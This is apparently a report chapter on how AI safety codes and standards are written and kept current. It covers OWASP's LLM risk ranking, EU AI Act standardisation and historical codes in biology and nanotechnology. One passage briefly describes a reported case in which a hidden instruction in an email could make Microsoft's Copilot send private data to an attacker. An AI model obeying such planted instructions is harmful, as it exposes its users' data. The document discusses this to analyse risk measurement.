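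Differences in reporting can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are 1,000 successful prompt injections in a year and 400 serious cases of misinformation. If 2% of the prompt injections and 50% of the misinformation cases become public, the records will contain 20 prompt injections and 200 cases of misinformation. Misinformation will seem ten times as common, although prompt injection happened two and a half times as often.

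Vulnerability databases add a different bias. They mainly cover flaws in products that many organisations use, so they usually omit a weakness in a chatbot that one bank built for its own customers. They also include flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send private data to an attacker. The flaw has an entry in the main public database, although Microsoft fixed it and said that it had affected no customers.

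The Copilot flaw also shows how hard these records are to classify, because it involved both a prompt injection and a disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier that gives each record a single label based on the outcome will undercount prompt injection. Other prompt injections could be labelled as excessive agency, since Respan describes that category as covering damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. Labelling alone could therefore explain the low count for prompt injection, even if defences did nothing to reduce it. The leaders could test this explanation by having people read a sample of the records and note both the cause and the outcome of each incident.

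Classifiers make ordinary mistakes too, and these matter most for rare categories. If 200 of the 6,639 records are really about prompt injection, a classifier that recognises 80% of them will find 160. If it also wrongly applies the label to 3% of the other 6,439 records, it will add 193 false cases, so more than half of the 353 it reports will be wrong. The leaders also left out 1,075 records, about 14% of the collection, because they lacked detail. If 200 of those were prompt injections, the true number in the collection would be 400 instead of 200. To measure such errors, people would have to check extra records from the rare categories, because a random sample of 400 would contain only about 12 prompt injections.

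Even an accurate count would not measure how risky each kind of system is. If 10,000 chatbots produce 100 incidents and 500 AI agents produce 50, the chatbots have caused more incidents, but each agent is ten times as likely to cause one. OWASP's web list avoids this problem by using the share of tested applications that have a given flaw. A count also gives a wasted afternoon the same weight as the theft of a million medical records.

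These problems make the agreement on excessive agency more valuable, because votes and incident records tend to go wrong in different ways. The two are not fully independent, though, since many voters will have read about the same widely reported incidents. Larry Maccherone, a software executive quoted by ReversingLabs, is sceptical of the high ranking because he thinks AI systems need enough freedom to find and repair their own faults. His objection is mainly about the remedy. Even if he is right that more freedom would eventually make a system safer, it could still cause frequent damage today.

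### Security companies among the voters

Many of the people and companies connected to the list earn money from the risks it ranks. Wilson is a senior executive at Exabeam, a security company. In March 2026, OWASP (2026) announced eight new sponsors, whose money helps pay for its research. It also listed five former sponsors that larger security companies had bought, and presented the purchases as a sign of its influence on the AI security market. One of the five, Lakera, sells protection against prompt injection. Respan uses its guide to the list to advertise tests with findings labeled by OWASP category number.

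A fairly small group of voters could change the ranking even if everyone votes honestly. If 30% of voters work for security vendors, they might rate prompt injection 9.5 out of 10 because they see attacks every day, while everyone else rates it 7. The average would be 7.75. If both groups rate disclosure 7.5, prompt injection ranks first, but it would rank second without the vendors' votes.

None of this shows that vendors tilted the vote. Vendors have different interests, and a company that sells filters against prompt injection gains from a different ranking than one that sells controls on what agents are allowed to do. The advice to assume that someone will fool the model also works against companies selling filters, though it helps those selling access controls. Misinformation's low rank is consistent with vendor influence, because many security products don't address it, but security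 specialists with nothing to sell might have voted the same way.

There seems to be no public breakdown of the vote by employer, which would be the most direct evidence. OWASP could ask voters what kind of organisation they work for, publish the totals for each kind without names, and recount the vote without vendors. If the order stayed the same, the suspicion would be much weaker.

Giving some weight to incidents limits how much any group of voters can sway the result, but it doesn't eliminate vendors' influence. Security companies find and report many of the flaws listed in vulnerability databases, and they are likely to search hardest for the kinds they sell protection against.

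## Getting the text adopted and kept current

OWASP can't make anyone follow its list, but a software company that ignores the list may struggle to sell to a bank whose auditors treat it as a baseline. Most voluntary texts similarly depend on a customer, an insurer, a court or a legislature to attach consequences to ignoring them.

### What gives a voluntary text force

The simplest way for a company to adopt a text is to sign it in public. Critics can then quote the promise back at the company, and in the United States the FTC can treat a breach as deception. But often nobody checks whether the company is keeping its promise, and the company can usually withdraw a promise that becomes inconvenient.

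Purchasing rules are stronger because the customer can refuse to pay. Since October 2014, the British government has required suppliers on certain contracts involving personal or sensitive data to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers five basic security controls. Such a rule affects only companies that want the contract. A small supplier will usually comply, but an AI developer with more customers than it can serve may turn down the sale.

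A certificate lets a buyer rely on an auditor's check instead of making its own. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a 2025 companion standard covers the bodies that audit and certify against it, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Certification shows that a company has procedures for handling risks, not that its models are safe. It may not satisfy the law either. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for the AI Act's rule on quality management, partly because ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas the Act focuses on harm to people's health, safety and rights.

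Insurers have a direct interest in good practice. In the 1890s, American fire insurers supported the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they had to pay for the fires that bad wiring caused. An insurer can charge careful customers less, but it needs data from enough past claims to know which precautions matter. Part of the industry is instead moving towards excluding AI risks from coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers that use them have little reason to check how their customers manage the excluded risks.

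Courts can use a voluntary text to decide what counts as reasonable care. In 1928, two tugs lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an American appeals court held in 1932 that the tugs were unseaworthy without them. A claimant could similarly point to a published safety code as evidence that a precaution was known and affordable, even if most developers had not adopted that precaution. This gives companies a reason to keep strict precautions out of the code.

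Finally, a legislature can refer to the text in a law. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence against some lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Much of the European Union's product safety law uses a similar but more formal arrangement.

### The committee route through JTC 21

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, this work belongs to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The normal route goes like this:

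1. The Commission sends a request that lists the subjects and the legal requirements to cover. The standards bodies may refuse it. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. National standards bodies appoint experts to JTC 21. Organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups also send people. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they neither vote nor draft.
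3. A working group writes the draft. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements).
4. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote. Anyone in a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness.
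5. The working group goes through the comments and revises the draft.
6. National bodies hold a formal vote on the final text, in which larger countries' votes count for more.
7. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission checks it against the Act and the request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that a company is breaking the law. A member state or the European Parliament can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

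Because so much depends on citation, the European Commission's check is fairly demanding. Its checklist requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, two months before the drafters' first deadline, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts. The Commission reports that they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

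### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act came into force, so the drafters began writing detailed rules for a law that was still changing. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) called the subject "technically complex and novel" and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. The new deadline was only 69 days away, which was hardly realistic for ten subjects. CEN and CENELEC missed it too, according to EPRS.

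CEN and CENELEC then took several steps to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025, they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. Two weeks later, they asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to publish a standard without a formal vote if its public enquiry vote was positive. JTC 21 later set strict time limits for resolving comments. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the October measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

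Their concern seems reasonable, especially about comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that when the two bodies skip the formal vote, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Suppose a hospital engineer notices that a test in a draft would pass a system that misses rare tumours. If the national bodies vote for the draft anyway, the faulty test could appear in the published standard. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but only if its officials spotted the fault or learned of the engineer's comment. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and point out that working groups still see each draft before the enquiry.

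Legislators dealt with the remaining delay by postponing the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending regulation known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", came into force on 27 July 2026. Its preamble lists the late standards as one reason for the change, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The rules for high-risk uses such as employment, education and border management now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

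The postponement spares companies from complying without technical guidance, but it also means that late standards helped delay the duties they were supposed to support. A company that dislikes those duties may therefore gain from slow drafting, though there is no good evidence that any company slowed JTC 21 down for this reason. The Commission could remove this incentive by writing its own "common specifications", which the Act allows where standards are missing or inadequate. In reply to an inquiry in February 2026, it wrote that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

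As of October 2026, the Commission had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, including how the provider controls and documents a system throughout its life. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the standards bodies' approval to June.

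JTC 21's other published documents don't have this legal effect. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 18 published documents and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports on data governance and sustainability, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. Those still in development included the drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight, datasets and cybersecurity, which contain much of what an engineer would need. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need another extension.

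### The standard and the open code compared

The Commission also convened the open code for general-purpose AI under the same Act, which makes it tempting to compare the two timetables.

| Stage | Open code | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's invitation or first request | 30 July 2024 | 22 May 2023 |
| First draft open to public comment | 14 November 2024 | 30 October 2025 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 12 July 2026 |
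| Official recognition | August 2025 | 14 October 2026 |
| Time from start to final text | Just over 11 months | Nearly 38 months |

The code took less than a third as long as the standard EN 18286, and the Commission was still waiting for the other standards it had requested. However, almost all of the difference arose before the public saw a draft. The code's first draft came out 107 days after the invitation, while the enquiry on EN 18286 began 892 days after the first request. The code then took 238 days to reach its final text, and the standard took 255.

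These periods cover different work. The code's first draft was a sketch with open questions, and its drafters rewrote it twice in public. By the time a standard reaches its enquiry, national experts have already argued over most of it. JTC 21 therefore held much of its debate in private. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents from outsiders, and their code of conduct bars experts from revealing other participants' identities or employers.

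Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman. The European Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the public has no overriding right to see it. Someone who wants to change a standard needs to see it before then, though the legal point may be sound. The Commission also admitted that it has no official figures on experts' employers. It cited an internal survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory had found that most came from companies and consultancies. Both counts could be accurate if some consultants described themselves as independent. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission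 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The comparison is also imperfect because the two texts do different jobs:

- **Subject.** The code is for a small number of companies that develop general-purpose models. EN 18286 has to work for a hospital supplier, a recruitment firm and a maker of border control software.
- **Legal effect.** Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, as EPRS notes. A company that signs the code may find regulators easier to deal with, but they don't have to presume that it complies.
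- **Level of detail.** The Commission's request calls for objectively verifiable criteria and, where applicable, methods of testing. Most of the code's commitments leave the choice of method to the company.

Even so, an easier job can't fully explain the code's speed. Its drafters worked from a finished law, could decide the text without a vote, and knew that the Commission could impose common rules if they failed. An expert committee with the same advantages might also have finished much sooner. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the code remains the main practical guide for their developers.

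### Two bridges to a formal standard

A government can combine the two methods by developing a text with public input and then giving it to a standards body. Britain has done this for AI security, and NIST is trying it in the United States.

| Step | UK AI cyber security code | NIST's documentation templates |
|---|---|---|
| Early public input | May to August 2024 | From March 2025 |
| Government publishes a text | 31 January 2025 | July 2026, as a draft |
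| Further public comment | National consultation on the draft standard | Until 16 September 2026 |
| Standards body publishes a version | April 2025, as a specification | Still to come |
| Formal standard | 8 December 2025 | Still to come |

When the British government published its code, it announced the same day that it would submit it to ETSI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Announces "World-First" AI Security Standard*. Companies therefore knew that the 13 principles might soon become more than government advice. ETSI's members can approve a technical specification themselves, so they published one within three months and left the national bodies' approval for the European Standard.

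That standard is now in place across Europe, but it doesn't give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC, and asked them only to take ETSI's work into account as appropriate. JTC 21 is still writing its own cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, and a company that has followed the British principles from the start may have to check its work again when it appears. Anyone who wants a text to have legal effect therefore needs to find out which body the law recognises before choosing where to send it.

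According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, NIST started its Zero Drafts because people in the field kept asking for standards on some topics as soon as possible and for expertise from a very wide range of people. These are hard to combine, but NIST hopes to achieve both by collecting public input before the committee stage. Besides the documentation templates, NIST is working on a text about testing AI systems, and published a detailed outline for comment before drafting it.

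The documentation draft was the first to appear, about 16 months after the project began. The next steps are a revision, which NIST described as "possibly final", and submission to a standards body. So far the project has widened participation more clearly than it has saved time. Any time saved has to come during the standards committee's work, but the committee could reopen every question the public already discussed. NIST could make this less likely by explaining, when it submits the text, why it rejected the main alternatives.

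Copyright can cause trouble when a crowd-sourced text is handed to a standards body. CEN and CENELEC take over the rights to exploit what experts contribute, and their members sell the resulting standards, as ISO does. ETSI publishes its standards for free. Volunteers who helped write a free text may resent having to pay for the improved version, and small firms may keep using the old one. A convener can avoid this by choosing a body that publishes for free, or by agreeing with the body in advance that the original text will stay available and that the convener may update it.

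### Keeping the text current

Once other people rely on a text, even a small change can affect contracts, audits and court cases. Each version therefore needs a number, a date and a list of changes. Because OWASP's ranking changes, a contract that requires a supplier to fix "risk number five" is unclear unless it gives the ranking's year.

Laws and contracts can refer to a text with or without a date. A dated reference, such as EN 18286:2026, always means that edition, so companies know what they have to do, but the reference becomes outdated unless someone changes it. An undated reference means the latest edition, so it stays current, but a private committee can alter people's legal duties without a legislature's approval. For a fast-moving subject like AI, a reasonable compromise is to use dated references with a fixed transition period, such as 12 months, during which companies may follow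 either the old or the new edition.

A review date prompts someone to check whether the advice still works. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, which is too slow for advice on testing AI models. An annual review would suit most AI texts better, with an extra one after a serious incident or when researchers break a recommended safeguard. The IETF found that reviews may not happen if skipping them has no consequences. An expiry date is more reliable. The IETF's working drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, so even if nobody reviews a draft, readers can see that it has lapsed.

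Reviews also cost money. If a code has 60 clauses and an editor spends two days a year checking the evidence for each, that takes 120 working days, or more than half a full-time job. Volunteers may do this for the first year or two, while the project attracts attention. Before publishing the first version, a convener should name an owner and secure several years of funding, or put an expiry date on the cover if it can't.

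Advice can do harm long after experts have abandoned it. A 2003 NIST guide encouraged organisations to make people choose complicated passwords and change them regularly. Users responded with predictable changes, such as adding 1 to the end. In 2017, NIST advised against forcing regular changes, and the 2003 guide's main author, Bill Burr, said publicly that he regretted much of what he had written. Years later, many employers still made their staff change passwords regularly, often because an auditor's checklist or a contract required it. In 2025, NIST turned its advice into a requirement by changing "should not" to "shall not".

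Deleting the old page would not have reached those employers. The owner should instead leave the withdrawn text where people will look for it, with a notice at the top that explains why it was withdrawn and links to its replacement. The owner should also keep a list of the laws, contracts and certification schemes known to refer to the text, and write to the people responsible for them.

To know whether a text needs changing, its owner has to find out what people do with it. Download and signature counts don't show this, because people download a text mostly out of curiosity and sign it to state their intentions. If 400 organisations claim to follow a code's rule on outside testing, the owner could pick 50 at random and ask each for its latest test report. If 30 can produce one, probably between 190 and 290 of the 400 carry out the tests. The owner could also ask the other 20 what stopped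 them, which would help with the next version.

Even records of practice can be misleading. In 2009, researchers reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist from the World Health Organization. Ontario then required its hospitals to report their use of such checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of these hospitals, which reported very high use, and found that the death rate had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist's designers wanted, which only someone watching operations could discover.

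## What happened in biology, nanotechnology and climate intervention

The researchers in Ontario could compare death rates before and after hospitals adopted the checklist. Few such figures exist for codes in emerging technologies. But biologists, nanotechnology companies and climate scientists have written enough codes, some decades ago, that we can compare who helped write them, who followed them and what difference they made.

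### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974, a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them.

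Attendance at the Asilomar conference was by invitation only. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers wanted people who were doing or planning the research, plus experts on its hazards, and thought a small meeting would make the discussion franker.

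Some of the invited experts lacked the relevant expertise. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel which of them had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Most participants were molecular biologists, and many had only basic training in working with dangerous germs.

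A single dissenter could still have some influence. In the working group on viruses, Andrew Lewis alone wanted to delay experiments with animal viruses until scientists had developed safer carriers for the DNA. A day later, all eight signatories supported a new text in which the group endorsed "biological containment", the use of bacteria and DNA carriers that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

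The organisers wrote a provisional statement on the third night and had until noon the next day to get it approved. Berg wanted to avoid formal ballots, but participants soon began voting on individual points by a show of hands. When Berg called the final vote, the biologist Stanley Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. About four people voted against the statement. The organisers then redrafted it to reflect the votes and the written comments that arrived after the meeting.

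The day after the conference, a new committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, based largely on the Asilomar discussions. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (the least strict) to P4, and a level of biological containment. A university that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants.

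The rules clearly changed what scientists did. Researchers had to find or build special laboratories, and according to Fredrickson, NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. It is much harder to tell whether the rules prevented any accidents. By 1977, experts had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, so some of the precautions may have been unnecessary. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge the conference by what people learned later. He had a stake in the question because he directed NIH when it issued the guidelines.

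### Who and what Asilomar left out

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter opposing any decision without public participation. Organisers handed out copies, but the participants never formally discussed it. Later critics have objected to both the guest list and the agenda. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that treating Asilomar as a model implies that geneticists have a right to push research to its limits unless it poses a technically defined risk. The participants mostly discussed accidental releases, leaving aside biological weapons and the question of whether people should alter human genes.

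The narrow agenda did make agreement possible in four days. A larger and more varied meeting would have struggled to assign containment levels to dozens of kinds of experiment, and it might not have agreed to resume the research at all. Critics object to the narrow agenda partly for this last reason.

The organisers also left out enforcement. Their provisional statement had a section on it, but participants never discussed that section and it mainly concerned American institutions, so Berg and colleagues moved an outline of how to monitor compliance to an appendix. The omission mattered little for American laboratories that depended on NIH grants, but NIH had no such control over companies funded by investors, and Congress never passed a law to cover private laboratories.

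### The residents of Cambridge

In 1976, Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in densely populated Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard, called public hearings. The city council then imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research and had the city manager appoint a review board. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains why the manager appointed residents rather than scientists or a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He thought the two sides of a mixed panel would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Scientists, he believed, were already divided, and it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who hadn't made up their minds. The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit* reports that he called all nine members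 "laymen", although one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The others included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor.

The manager chose the board's members, so the drafting was not open, but other residents could send the board questions and concerns. The members had no research of their own to protect. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

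The council turned most of their recommendations into law in February 1977 by nine votes to none. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and added several local conditions:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its biohazards committee needed at least one community representative with no ties to the institution.
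- Researchers had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers' intestines, and to report unusual illnesses.
- P4 experiments were illegal.

Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

Most of these additions protected people who worked in or lived near the laboratories, which suggests that the residents brought a different perspective from the scientists at Asilomar. The residents also listened to expert evidence and kept the scientists' basic system. This case offers little support for the view that laypeople either panic or approve whatever experts tell them.

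But the board's agenda was nearly as narrow. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) notes that the board regarded the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond its task. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate completely ignored deliberate misuse. The city manager had asked the board only about public health, so different members would probably not have widened the discussion much.

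### Why companies accepted the rules

The Cambridge ordinance was based on the city's power to protect public health, so unlike NIH's rules it applied to companies. It nearly disappeared before any company had to follow it. Scheffler found that the city accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and by spring 1979 the committee in charge had lost too many members to function. Nobody seems to have noticed the repeal until 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory in the city.

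Biogen helped the city restore the rules instead of taking advantage of the gap. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and it was preparing to spend millions of dollars on a building. Cambridge had already debated recombinant DNA, whereas a neighbouring city might start that debate after construction had begun. Biogen agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to have its whole permit reviewed every year, because the city could then have shut it down at any renewal. The council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981.

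Another company, the Genetics Institute, had trouble when it tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no rules for such laboratories. About 200 residents came to a meeting on the plan, the city wouldn't issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It met further opposition in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Other places copied the approach. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area with their own rules by 2024, and Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strict ordinance created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry in the city.

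Company papers support part of this argument, because Biogen's managers wrote that they preferred a city where the dispute was already settled. But they also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and the industry grew quickly in California under looser rules. The ordinance evidently didn't drive companies away, but it's less clear whether it attracted many that wouldn't have come anyway.

Its effect on safety is unknown too. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. Because places with weaker rules also had no known crisis, we can't conclude that the ordinance prevented one. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained that the city prohibited experiments at MIT that NIH allowed.

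Cambridge has since found a sensible way to keep its recombinant DNA rules current. Under the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), changes to the NIH guidelines take effect locally unless the health commissioner acts on them within sixty days. If NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force.

### Asilomar again, 2025

In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, joined by artists, social scientists and campaigners. About 300 people took part, according to *On Trust* (Kong, 2025). Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that they included 60 "next-generation leaders" and discussed five themes, among them biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter welcomed the presence of Africans,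 who had been absent in 1975.

In an account from NC State's Genetic Engineering and Society Center, a young participant presents this variety as an answer to the criticism of 1975. The answer was only partial because the organisers still chose who came. Inf'OGM (2025), a French site critical of genetic engineering, called the meeting a closed-door event like the first. Another participant wrote on the campaign site GMWatch that most people there effectively worked in biotechnology. Both sites oppose much of the industry, but the organisers themselves described the participants as selected, which supports Inf'OGM's complaint.

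The way participants reached a result changed more. In 1975, they voted on one statement that a funding agency was waiting to adopt. In 2025, they wrote many statements, called "entreaties", revised them after the meeting and decided individually which to sign. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the final number as 27.

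This method protects people with minority views, since nobody has to accept wording they dislike. It also removes most of the pressure to resolve disagreements, because people who disagree can sign different texts. The 27 entreaties give a laboratory manager plenty to consider but no common rule to follow, and no agency has promised to make one from them.

### The community biologists' codes

By 2011, amateurs were doing biology in shared laboratories and at home, and a network called DIYbio decided that they needed a code of ethics. It organised one congress in London and another in San Francisco. These were more open than either Asilomar meeting, but not everyone could attend. The organisers invited each active local group to send one or two delegates, and other people could apply if there was room (Virtual Biosecurity Center, 2011).

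The congresses produced different codes, though both included safety, transparency, education, open access and peaceful purposes. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) added modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), respect, responsibility and accountability. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) added the environment and tinkering, on the grounds that tinkering leads to insight and innovation.

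Both codes contain the same three words on safety, "Adopt safe practices". A beginner can't learn from this how to dispose of a bacterial culture. The codes were probably more useful as a public statement of good intentions at a time when officials were worried about amateur biologists. According to notes on diyhpl.us (2011), one participant in San Francisco doubted even that, objecting that DIYbio was just an internet group, so a code would mislead law enforcement. He presumably meant that the police might think somebody was in charge.

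Nobody had the authority to enforce either code, and there seems to be no count of the groups that follow them. DIYbio's page *Code of Ethics* describes the codes as founding documents that groups may adapt, and neither has been formally revised since 2011. Shared laboratories often have much more specific house rules, because their landlords, insurers and members can insist on them. In Germany, the law also sets enforceable rules. In 2017, the authorities there warned amateurs that genetic engineering outside a licensed laboratory could bring a fine of up to €50,000.

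### Two codes for screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. To stop someone from ordering the genes of a dangerous virus, a company can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. In 2009, two groups of companies proposed different ways to screen orders.

The International Association Synthetic Biology, a group of mostly German companies, drafted a code under which a human expert would examine any suspicious match. Two large competitors, GENEART and DNA2.0, then suggested a cheaper method that would use software to check for a fixed list of dangerous sequences. This method is fast but misses any threat that isn't on the list.

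The difference in cost mattered because gene synthesis is a competitive business. Suppose software flags 5% of orders and an expert needs an hour, at $100, to check each flagged order. The checks add an average of $5 per order. A company that skips them can charge less, so each company has a reason to prefer a weak common standard to a strong one that its rivals ignore.

The industry nevertheless did not adopt the cheaper method. In November 2009, GENEART, DNA2.0 and three other companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and announced a protocol that included expert review. The German-led group finished its own code the same month, so the industry had two fairly similar standards.

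Commercial pressure probably explains much of this. Large drug companies and universities buy a lot of DNA and do not want a supplier that might appear in a news story about bioterrorism. Once one group of suppliers offered careful screening, the others risked looking careless. The American government was also preparing its own guidance, which gave companies a reason to show they could regulate themselves. Neither group opened its drafting to the public, so public participation can't explain the stricter outcome.

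The scientists interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* pointed out that the consortium is largely voluntary and covers only around 80% of orders. Someone with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier, so a share that would be high for most codes still leaves a risk here.

Screening is also one of the few practices in these fields that outsiders have tested. In 2023, MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The test shows that a company can follow a screening procedure and still ship what the procedure is meant to catch, although screening may stop less skilled buyers.

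In 2024, the White House told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

### Nanotechnology

Nanomaterials have at least one dimension of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and a substance can behave differently at that size. Titanium dioxide, for example, is a white pigment in paint but is transparent in sunscreen when its particles are small enough. In the early 2000s, companies were already selling nanomaterials, though toxicologists knew little about their effects on people or the environment.

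The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense wrote a joint method for assessing the risks. They published a draft of the *Nano Risk Framework* in February 2007, took public comments for about a month and issued the final version in June. A company using it works through six steps:

1. Describe the material and what it is for.
2. Profile its properties, hazards and likely exposures, from manufacture to disposal.
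3. Evaluate the risks, using cautious assumptions where data are missing.
4. Decide how to manage those risks.
5. Decide whether to go ahead, and record the reasons.
6. Review the decision when new information appears.

The comment stage did not win over the sceptics. In April 2007, a coalition including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO rejected the framework as fundamentally flawed. They feared that a voluntary scheme designed by a manufacturer would delay regulation, and they complained that workers and the public had not been involved from the start. They objected to the project itself, so better answers to their comments would hardly have helped.

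DuPont committed to using the framework and tried it on three materials. One was tiny iron particles for cleaning polluted groundwater, which DuPont decided not to use at its own sites until it knew more about what happened to them afterwards. This is a small example of a voluntary text affecting a decision. It helped that DuPont's managers had authority over the people who had to follow the procedure.

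Some other companies borrowed from the framework, and in 2011 ISO published a technical report based on it. But there is no reliable count of users, and DuPont's case studies are the company's own account of its work. Nobody seems to have compared products assessed under the framework with products that weren't.

In Britain, an investment firm, a nanotechnology trade association and the Royal Society started work on the Responsible Nano Code in 2006. Their working group included companies such as BASF, Unilever and Tesco, a trade union, and consumer and development organisations. The group held a public consultation in 2007 and published seven principles in 2008, on subjects including board responsibility, worker safety and openness with the public.

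The group planned to measure companies against the code, which would have given investors a way to put pressure on them. The scheme never became an established benchmark, and no list of formal signatories seems to exist. The drafters reached a broader range of people than DuPont and Environmental Defense had, but no company was as committed to using the code.

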